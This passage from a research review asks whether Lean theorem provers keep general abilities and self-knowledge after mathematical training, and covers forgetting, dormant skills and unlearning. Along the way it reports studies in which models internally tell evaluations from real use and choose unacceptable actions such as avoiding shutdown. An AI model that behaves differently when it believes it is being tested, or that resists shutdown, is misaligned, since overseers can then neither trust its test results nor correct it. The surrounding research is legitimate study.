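The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure such knowledge. One part contains examples labeled as either evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used this part to study the internal activity of eleven models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the depth in the network at which the distinction appears changed with model size.

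Newer work compares base and chat-trained models more directly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models, among them Qwen3-8B, from which Goedel-Prover-V2-8B descends. They began with 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair they recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and subtracted the second list from the first. The average difference gives a direction v. The score of any new prompt x, whose activity is a(x), is then

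s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

A higher score means that the activity looks more like ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues tried this on real conversations and on questions from an honesty test. In every model, at the best layer of the network, a randomly chosen conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For the Olmo3 models, whose developers published the intermediate training stages, the separation already existed in the base model. It became clearly stronger after supervised fine-tuning on conversations and then levelled off. The models rarely put any of this into words. About 5% of Qwen3-8B's answers showed some sign of it, and a judge model rated nearly all of those signs as weak or ambiguous.

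It would be a stretch to call the base model's ability to recognise tests self-knowledge. Exam questions look different from what people type to a chatbot, and a model trained to predict text should learn the difference. Self-knowledge would also require the model to represent the test as something happening to itself, and the probe cannot show whether it does. Larger Qwen models may not recognise tests better than smaller ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that recognition rose steadily with size in other model families, but the Qwen models did not follow this trend, and the main analysis left them out.

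### Do models know their own tendencies?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with what the models did. They used nine behavioural tests and twelve model set-ups, including DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without brief reasoning before the answer. In one test, a model answers exam questions correctly and then receives an objection, and the researchers count how often it abandons its correct answers in each school subject. A model with access to its own tendencies should be able to predict the subjects in which it does this most.

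The models' predictions about themselves barely correlated with their real behaviour, averaging 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it reached 0.28 when the same models answered for "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the predictions were averaged from what other models said about themselves. The models therefore had a rough theory of AI assistants, and asking about "you" mainly made their predictions more flattering. The frontier models in the study were no better at predicting how they differed from other models.

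Experiments on introspection suggest slightly more self-knowledge. Researchers add a pattern that stands for some concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally answered that nothing had happened, although its internal activity carried a clear signal. Giving it a document beforehand that argued AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points, so a plain question alone can easily miss this ability.

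This detection probably does not come from pretraining alone. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found none in base models, and in one Olmo model it appeared with preference training, the stage in which a model learns to produce answers that people or other models prefer.

Some apparent introspection has a simpler explanation. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards it could often say what its first word would be, although nobody had trained it to do this. It had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and a question about the prompt brought up the same word. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions that a model may also predict its own judgements well simply because similar models judge alike.

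### The "I" in a proof attempt

A line such as "I should check the case n = 2 first" in a prover's chain of thought shows none of the four kinds of self-knowledge in the table. It includes neither the model's name nor any fact about language models, and it would read the same in training, in a test or in ordinary use. It also isn't evidence that the model knows its own habits, since any student would check small cases.

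According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 often writes "I" because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. An earlier model, R1-Zero, tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. Human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a natural conversational style, another model produced more examples in that style, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the results. DeepSeek warns that the lively style reflects its engineering choices and may make users trust the model more than they should.

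In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a chat-trained OLMo model to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 attempts, it described a human day, with walks by the river or a jog through the park. The model followed the usual meaning of "I" in a diary, which is a person with a body. "I" usually refers to a person in a proof attempt too, one working by hand.

### Where self-knowledge comes from

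In the same study, Šekrst counted phrases in the training text of two families of small models and tested the models at many points in their training to trace how a model comes to write "I" as an AI. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurred in the 383 billion tokens of the older family's pretraining text. It occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection of web text and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations for supervised fine-tuning.

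The newer base model often wrote about talking machines but seldom wrote as one, and when it did, it was continuing a story about a chatbot 74% of the time. After chat training, first-person statements about being an AI became common, but they depended heavily on the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The finished model referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of answers with the template and 5.2% without it.

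The same division appears, less clearly, in a small Qwen model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B on introspective questions. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the chat model's, and "philosophy" in under 9% and 34%. The two versions received differently formatted prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

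This suggests that provers built from a purely pretrained model, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, differ from those built from a chat model, such as Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. The inference is tentative, because the models in Šekrst's study had at most 1.4 billion weights and the web has since filled up with chatbot transcripts. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that web pages in the training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A base model trained on enough of those answers may write like an assistant before any chat training.

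Text by other models may also explain why so many systems get their own maker wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) catalogued the varieties of this mistake. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial and open models claimed at some point to come from another developer. Some made more than one false claim: five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. In *STEMMA* (2026), the usual false answers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

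These models may give the wrong name because developers trained them on answers written by a more famous model. A model might also just produce the most likely name for a chatbot's maker, which it could learn from any large collection of recent web text. If a company built the model on someone else's weights, the old name may have survived the retraining, so a prover that calls itself Qwen could in fact be descended from Qwen. The model doesn't look up its identity in any of these cases. It may produce a correct name in the same way, except that the developer made sure the correct name was the most likely.

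### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI affects a model by training four models on different data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, which meant discarding about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

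The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between an acceptable and an unacceptable action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The ordinary model chose the unacceptable action 45% of the time, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time. The model with the added stories about badly behaved AI chose it 51% of the time, and the model with the stories about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time.

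Random choice would score 50%, so the ordinary model and the one with the bad examples may have had hardly any preference. The drop to 9% is much stronger evidence of one. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After identical chat training, with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour, the model with the good examples still chose badly only 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. The model with the bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after chat training.

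The added text worked nearly as well when it came late in training. Tice and colleagues gave a finished base model another billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of them good examples. After chat training, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read such examples throughout. However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that similar late training did not consistently carry over to behaviour its examples did not demonstrate, and that small amounts of conflicting data afterwards could override it.

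These experiments show that a model can base its own choices on descriptions of AI systems in general. The prompt had already told the model that it was an AI, so the experiments don't show that it worked out on its own that the descriptions apply to it. A prover that receives a bare theorem in Lean isn't told that it is an AI.

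## How much general ability mathematical training removes

The largest measured loss in a prover is in tool use. A chat model given a description of a weather service and a question about rain in Oslo can write a request in the format the service expects. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, tested the 32B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 and the model it was trained from, Qwen3-32B. (The 32B version therefore had the same kind of starting point as the 8B one.) On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of this skill, Qwen3-32B averaged 85.7%. After supervised fine-tuning on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, the model averaged 5.4%.

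The same fine-tuning that almost eliminated the other skill raised the share of MiniF2F problems the model solved within 32 attempts from 14.3% to 84.0%.

One tool-use score rose, on leaderboard questions where none of the tools provided are useful and the model should not call any. Qwen3-32B correctly called none 80% of the time, and the fine-tuned prover 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because a model that never calls a tool gets every such question right. The prover's low scores on the other questions show that it no longer writes tool calls, even when instructed to. They don't show that it lost the underlying knowledge, since a little retraining restored most of the skill.

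The prover was then trained with reinforcement learning on Lean problems, and its leaderboard average rose to 18.4%. Nearly all the loss therefore occurred during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may not explain the partial recovery, because the developers also averaged several saved versions of the model late in training.

### Mathematics in ordinary language

Some provers do badly even on prose questions about mathematics, which are closer to their work than weather services are. For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 university-level problems and rewrote many of them in easier forms. In one form, the model gives a short answer and writes no Lean. In another, it chooses from a list the theorem or concept that would help most. For a problem about how long a random walk takes to reach either of two boundaries, for instance, the right choice is the optional stopping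 theorem.

The models they tested include DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base and provers that two different teams trained from it:

| Model | Lean proofs | Short answers | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | 1.25% | 25.9% | 53.08% |
| The same after DeepSeek's fine-tuning | 9.06% | 32.1% | 32.53% |
| The same after reinforcement learning as well | 11.25% | 37.0% | 33.90% |
| Goedel-Prover, fine-tuned from the same base | 10.62% | 4.9% | 21.23% |

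DeepSeek's prover and Goedel-Prover are about equally good at Lean, but DeepSeek's answers a third of the prose questions correctly and Goedel-Prover almost none. If there were 81 questions, which would fit the percentages, Goedel-Prover got four right. On the choice of method, it scores close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A plausible reason for the difference between the provers is that DeepSeek added comments in ordinary language to part of its fine-tuning data, while Goedel-Prover learned to go straight from a formal statement to a proof.

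Fine-tuning improved the short answers of DeepSeek's prover but lowered its score for choosing a method by 20 points. Smaller differences mean little, because the model in the third row scored about 5 points higher on both prose tests when it was listed with a search procedure for Lean proofs, even though its weights were the same. A prover that answers an English question in Lean would presumably get no credit, whatever knowledge it retains.

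Yuan and colleagues also put the correct choice of method into the prompt as a hint before asking for a Lean proof. The hint helped two general DeepSeek models but substantially hurt Goedel-Prover, so English text still affected what Goedel-Prover wrote.

Kimina-Prover kept much more. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7B version of it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. With suitable prompts, the prover still wrote good solutions in prose. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 78.7% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and from 16.7% to 11.0% on the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest. The AIME drop is fewer than two of the contest's 30 problems, though the gap was larger when each model had four or eight attempts.

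Liang and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, arguing that because it rewards only the final Lean proof, it teaches a prover to split a theorem into trivial pieces and leave them to Lean's automatic tactics, at the expense of real planning. Their experiment does not rule out other causes. The model has "Distill" in its name, which normally means that it learned by imitating a larger model, so imitation may have caused the harm.

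Liang and colleagues noticed another weakness in DeepSeek-Prover-V2. When given lemmas that were already proved, it tended to ignore them and try to prove the theorem from scratch. General models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at using the lemmas, and the researchers ended up using those models to write the final proofs.

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple and UC San Diego, similarly describes specialised provers as brittle at language-intensive tasks such as correcting errors and applying existing theorems. It cites Liang and colleagues for this, so the remark is not a second measurement. It also notes that general reasoning models solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in prose, while the best open provers solve 13% in Lean. That comparison involves different models doing different tasks, so a prover could score lower without having lost any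 ability.

*FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems for provers, offers a fairer comparison between two models descended from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prose that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote before its Lean code was correct less often than DeepSeek-R1's and contained less "effective reflection", roughly meaning second thoughts that improve the argument. *FATE* does not establish whether the specialised training caused this. R1 also had reinforcement learning that strengthened its reasoning in prose, so the gap may reflect R1's improvement rather than a loss in the prover.

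None of these studies asked a prover what another person believes, or what the prover itself is. There seem to be no published scores for how well any Lean prover models people or itself. To judge whether this knowledge survives mathematical training, we have to rely on tests of other abilities and on experiments with general models that went through similar stages of training.

### Continued pretraining

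The one clear before-and-after comparison for continued pretraining in the provers' family shows a gain in general ability. In 2024, Shao and colleagues made DeepSeekMath-Base by training a coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5, on another 500 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Scores rose from 49.1% to 54.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects that include law, history and psychology, and from 55.2% to 59.5% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks on which earlier language models had done poorly.

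These scores come from an old model and are low by current standards, so only their direction matters here. A model that had lost much of its knowledge of law and psychology would have had trouble gaining almost 6 points overall. A tenth of the training text was still general web text, which probably helped. However, an average over 57 subjects can hide a fall in some of them, and practice in mathematics may have raised the scores in the scientific ones.

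After a further round of continued pretraining, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base still chose the right method for 53% of the problems in *MathAdv*, the best result in its branch of the model family, though it was nearly useless as a Lean prover. The drop on *MathAdv* came later, with supervised fine-tuning.

### Imitation and practice

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation, with reinforcement learning, beginning with a survey of more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For each test they computed the relative gain over the base model, (new − old) / old, and averaged these gains within a group of tests. They then divided the average for one group by the average for mathematics:

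transferability = 100 × (average gain on other tests) / (average gain on mathematics)

If a model improved at mathematics, a negative value means it got worse elsewhere. Models tuned by reinforcement learning consistently had higher values than models tuned by imitation, which often had negative values on conversation, instruction-following and similar tests. However, the surveyed models also differed in size, design and data.

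So Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For the imitation versions, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. One version imitated solutions with long reasoning and the other imitated solutions without it. A third version made its own attempts at the same problems and earned a reward for each correct answer. Each group in this table averages four tests:

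| Version of Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Conversation, instructions, facts and common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, no long reasoning | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 as the "other reasoning" average for reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

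Both kinds of training improved the reasoning scores, including on coding, science and planning taken together. Their effects differed on the last group of tests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, the base model scored 69.2%, the model trained to imitate long reasoning scored 42.3%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0%. On MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, such as how long ordinary events last, the scores in the same order were 67.7%, 38.2% and 74.0%.

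MC-TACO is the closest of these tests to knowledge of everyday human life, though it is far from testing whether a model can track what Anna believes about her passport. The version that imitated solutions without long reasoning kept nearly all of its score, at 66.1%, so imitation alone did not remove this kind of common sense. Long, hesitant mathematical reasoning seems to have interfered with it.

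Some of the losses seem to come more from how the models answer than from what they no longer know. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a given answer contains made-up information. The reply is usually yes or no, so guessing should score about 50%. The version with long reasoning scored 2.3%, which suggests that it seldom answered in the expected form. Huan and colleagues also asked for an email to a boss announcing a resignation. In the reinforcement-learning version's reply, 14 words or word fragments ranked differently than in the base model's predictions. In the imitation version's reply, 158 did, including many instances of "Wait", a "Hmm" and an "Alright", which were habits carried over from mathematics.

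The gains from reinforcement learning need similar caution. The base model scored only 10% on CoQA, which tests question answering about a passage, and reinforcement learning raised the score to 28.2%. But a model with no chat training may fail such a test because it keeps writing after the answer. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to stop once it has answered, which is useful but adds nothing to its knowledge of people.

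The experiment also differs from a prover's training in that all its problems and solutions were in ordinary language. A prover that practises writing bare Lean gets no reward for writing good English, so reinforcement learning might protect it less than it protected Qwen3-14B. Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 offer some reassurance, since neither got worse at tasks outside its main one during reinforcement learning.

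### Distance from the old model

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each version's output had moved from the base model's, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. On IFEval prompts, which are unrelated to mathematics, the divergence was 0.283 for imitation without long reasoning and 0.019 for reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, it was 0.372 and 0.084, respectively.

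Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put this measure at the centre of an explanation. They argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers on the new task, whichever method does the moving. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it. The distance in their rule is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln [π₀(y) / π(y)]

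The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is averaged over prompts from the new task. The base model comes first, so the answers it gave most often count most. If the rule holds for provers, a developer could predict how much training will damage a prover's conversation just by comparing its answers to theorems before and after training.

Most of the evidence comes from a very small network that learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. The network could therefore succeed in many ways, just as a prover can write many valid proofs. The distance between its outputs on digits before and after this further training accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. The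 size of the change in its weights accounted for between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it.

They also trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and tested it on six general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning barely affected the general scores, while fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply with the mathematics data. In the language models, the distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, which is a good fit but leaves room for other causes.

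In reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning, a model learns from its own attempts and also from failed ones. To test which difference reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers. It forgot roughly as little as with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they instead used other models' successes and failures, the model forgot roughly as much as with plain fine-tuning. Training on the model's own attempts therefore seems to be what reduces forgetting.

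In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions, and fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitation is dangerous because the examples usually differ greatly from what the model would already produce, so a developer who chose closer examples could avoid much of the harm.

### A theorem with two training recipes

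Suppose a base model proves a certain theorem in 25% of its attempts. Its developers keep the successful attempts and train it until it writes only those proofs, in the same proportions as before. Each proof is now four times as likely as it was. It is simplest to measure the move with the tuned model first:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats

(A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) Now suppose they train the model to copy one particular proof from elsewhere, which the base model would have written in 1% of its attempts. That proof becomes a hundred times as likely:

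KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats

Both models now prove the theorem every time, but the second has moved more than three times as far.

The order of π and π₀ matters. In the order that the forgetting rule uses, both distances would be infinite, because each tuned model has stopped giving answers that the base model sometimes gave. Real models never reach a probability of exactly zero. If both tuned models still give their old alternatives in 1% of attempts, in the old proportions, the distances in the rule's order are about 2.9 and 4.5 nats, and the foreign proof still has the larger distance.

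The negative log probability of a foreign proof of realistic length under the base model could be far higher than this. If the proof has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, the total is about 112 nats.

Of all the ways to make a model succeed every time, keeping only its own successes gives the smallest KL divergence from the base model, with the tuned model as the first argument. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this, and also that, under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends up at the successful solution closest to the base model. Even the smallest divergence may be large. If the base model proves a harder theorem only once in a hundred attempts, keeping only its own proofs gives a divergence of ln 100.

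### Where the provers fall

Expert iteration is a middle case because it is close to the method that trains only on a model's own correct answers, but developers usually collect a large batch of proofs with one version of the model and train on the whole batch before collecting more. By the end of a batch, the model is learning from an earlier version's attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test methods that use slightly outdated attempts.

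The changes also accumulate over rounds of training. A base model might prove a certain theorem once in 1,000 attempts and, after several rounds on easier problems, once in 20. Training this current prover on its own successes then moves it ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, from where it was. Any version that always proves the theorem is at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the base model. Expert iteration deliberately seeks out theorems that earlier versions could not solve, so it keeps requiring shifts of this kind.

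*Mathesis* (2025) describes a recipe that starts closer to plain imitation. Its prover is built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B generated the proofs for the first round, and the new prover supplied its own only later. The placements below are inferences from the source of the proofs or reasoning, as there seem to be no published KL measurements for these provers.

| Training stage | Who wrote the examples | Likely distance from the starting model |
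|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in the DeepSeek, Kimina and second Goedel provers | The model in training | Small in each step |
| Expert iteration in Goedel-Prover-V2 | Mostly earlier versions of the prover | Middle, and growing with each round |
| Expert iteration in *Mathesis* | Another prover first, then its own versions | Middle, after a large first step |
| Fine-tuning of the first Goedel-Prover | A related prover first, then its own earlier versions | Middle to large |
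| Fine-tuning of Kimina-Prover | General models reconstructing the reasoning behind known proofs | Large |
| Fine-tuning of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | Mostly the 671B prover, which has a different base model | Large |

It is hard to tell how far training moved the first Goedel-Prover from its base model. Every round restarted from the base model, which kept small changes from accumulating in the weights, but by the eighth round the training examples came from a prover that was much better at Lean. The base model proves only 1.25% of the theorems in *MathAdv*, so it would seldom have written such proofs itself. Goedel-Prover's score of 4.9% on prose questions is consistent with a large change.

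DeepSeek-Prover-V2 671B was trained on bare Lean proofs from expert iteration and on reasoning from DeepSeek-V3. The two share a base model, so their writing was probably fairly similar to begin with. The 671B prover should therefore have kept more general ability than the 7B version, which first had to imitate a much larger model from another line.

Goedel-Prover-V2 32B fits the scale only partly. Qwen3-32B could solve few problems in Lean, so most of the proofs in its fine-tuning data must have been unlike what it would have written, and its tool use collapsed at that stage, as the theory predicts. But the amount of training, about 1.8 million examples, may also have mattered, and that distance alone would not explain why tool use in particular suffered so much. Perhaps tool use was easily lost because no example of a finished proof called for a tool.

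The 7B Kimina-Prover fits less well. If it learned by imitating its larger relative, it should have changed a lot from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, yet it lost only about 5 points on MATH. Its training examples were full of mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, which MATH also tests, so a large change on Lean problems may have done little harm to that ability. The examples would not have exercised its knowledge of what one person hides from another, so the small loss on MATH is weak evidence of whether that knowledge survived.

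## Whether lost abilities are erased or only dormant

Suppose Anna left her passport in a drawer, and someone asks a prover where she will look for it. The correct answer is the drawer, but the prover replies with the opening of a Lean theorem. It may have lost the knowledge needed to answer, or it may still have that knowledge and have lost only the habit of answering such questions.

A language model gives each possible next word a number, its logit, and the word's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Here are invented logits for a base model and two provers that might come from it:

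| Model | "drawer" | "suitcase" | "theorem" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Prover with a new habit | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Prover with lost knowledge | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10 |

Both provers write "theorem" more than 99% of the time, so they get the same score on a test. But if someone blocks the words that can open a Lean proof, the prover with the new habit answers "drawer" 95% of the time, while the other guesses. Real provers are rarely this easy to unblock, so researchers usually look for dormant knowledge by retraining a model briefly and checking what it can recall.

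### A hundred examples

Researchers seem to have tried this on only one prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 32B, whose average score for tool use had fallen from 85.7% to 5.4%. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned it for only about 50 steps on 100 examples in which a model searches Lean's library for a useful theorem and then writes a proof. The average rose to 78.4%, even though the examples included no weather services or other everyday tools and the test required a different format for tool requests. With 18,000 examples and roughly the same amount of training, the average was slightly lower, at 75.3%. A model learning the skill from scratch should have benefited from the extra variety, so the prover probably still had most of what it needed.

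The study had no control model that had never learned to use tools, so we don't know how fast such a model would have learned the skill. The prover's base model also wrote the tool-using part of each example, which may have made the examples unusually effective at restoring the prover's earlier tool use.

One part of the skill did not return. When no available tool was useful, the retrained prover correctly called none only 22% of the time, against 80% for the base model. Every retraining example had included a search, so the retraining may have taught it to call something whenever it could. A prover that learned to chat again after 50 steps might likewise have recovered a conversational style without the ability to work out what Anna believes.

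### Wrappers and shared shifts

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how fine-tuning can hide an ability in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained a small network to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b in strings that always contained one more b than a. The network could do this by counting a as before and adding one, which seems to be roughly what it learned. When fine-tuning used a small learning rate (small adjustments to the weights), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. They called this kind of thin layer over an intact ability a "wrapper". Larger learning rates changed more of the underlying ability.

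They also trained models to write simple stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They compared these with a control model that had never seen a twist. With one fine-tuning method, both models initially wrote twists in 12% of their stories. Thirty steps of retraining on twists raised this to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control, and after 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so the final scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

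*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studied facts instead of skills. A model learned the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people and how to answer questions about them, then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so correct answers had to come from what the model still stored. Accuracy on the untouched half was nearly 100% for copies taken at the point of collapse, and 96% for copies taken at the end of training on the new people. The researchers called the original drop in accuracy "spurious forgetting".

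A follow-up explains how so many facts can vanish from view at once. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe the change in the network's internal state for an old fact as a sum:

new state = old state + s·u + ε

The direction u and its size s are the same for all old facts of one kind, while ε differs from fact to fact. The shared part hides the facts, much as the 10 for "theorem" hid "drawer" in the table above, and it can be undone for all of them at once. ε damages each fact separately and builds up slowly.

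Palit and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a general language model, by fine-tuning it on documents about either invented people or real products. Both kinds of training made it stop recalling many facts it had known. They then calculated how each weight matrix had changed and removed the strongest direction from that change. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

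When the model was fine-tuned on invented people, some old facts came back during the fine-tuning, because the shared shift stopped helping once the model had to learn each new person separately. The old facts stayed hidden when it was fine-tuned on products, because the kind of product helps predict the manufacturer and so the shift kept helping. A prover is probably more like the model trained on products, since a general shift towards Lean helps with every theorem. Its other knowledge could stay hidden throughout training and still be there at the end. This is an extrapolation from a model with about a billion weights that was learning facts, not proofs.

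### How many weights change

If reinforcement learning left most of the weights unchanged, that would be another reason to expect old knowledge to survive. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96% of the weights had not changed. For R1-Zero, which has the same base model as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 671B, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

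Rounding explains part of this. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format in which a number has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008, which takes some 26 steps in the same direction at a typical step size of 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive some update at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the stored values stay the same. The training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues.

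Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a measure suited to bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. So the gap between the methods is real, and it is consistent with the smaller losses of ability that Huan and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

Still, the number of changed weights is a poor indicator of what a model has forgotten. In the letter-counting network, a dozen neurons were enough to hide an ability, while a small change to every weight might not hide any. Provers also normally go through supervised fine-tuning first, so most of their weights have probably changed before reinforcement learning begins.

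### Deliberate unlearning

Some researchers try to remove knowledge on purpose, for example about biological weapons, and their results suggest this is hard. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several removal methods to Llama 3 8B. They used questions whose answers cannot be guessed from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the removed facts and tested it on the rest. With every method, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy, as long as the removal had left its other abilities largely intact.

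Retraining can restore knowledge that prompting fails to reveal. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced the Yi-6B model's score on the removed material from 78.9% to 0%. Altered prompts and worked examples did not restore the score, but retraining raised it to 78.2%. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), current unlearning methods are still vulnerable to retraining, and even harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo their effects.

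A few removal methods withstand retraining better. Researchers retrained a model on two of the five topics deleted with the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). After 1,000 steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares its models with one that was never trained on the deleted data, and the model produced by its best method stayed close to that one throughout retraining.

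Deliberate deletion therefore seems possible. Mathematical training isn't designed to delete knowledge, and we shouldn't assume that it deletes more by accident than most of these unlearning methods do on purpose. The comparison is imperfect, though, because designers of unlearning methods try to protect the model's other abilities and usually train only briefly. A prover is trained for much longer, and nothing in the proof reward protects its knowledge of people.

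### When training does overwrite

A network can also run out of storage capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained a tiny model (6 million weights) on 17,000 tokens per weight, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even when they penalised changes to its old predictions. A similar model trained on only 20 tokens per weight could improve without that loss. High learning rates also increased forgetting.

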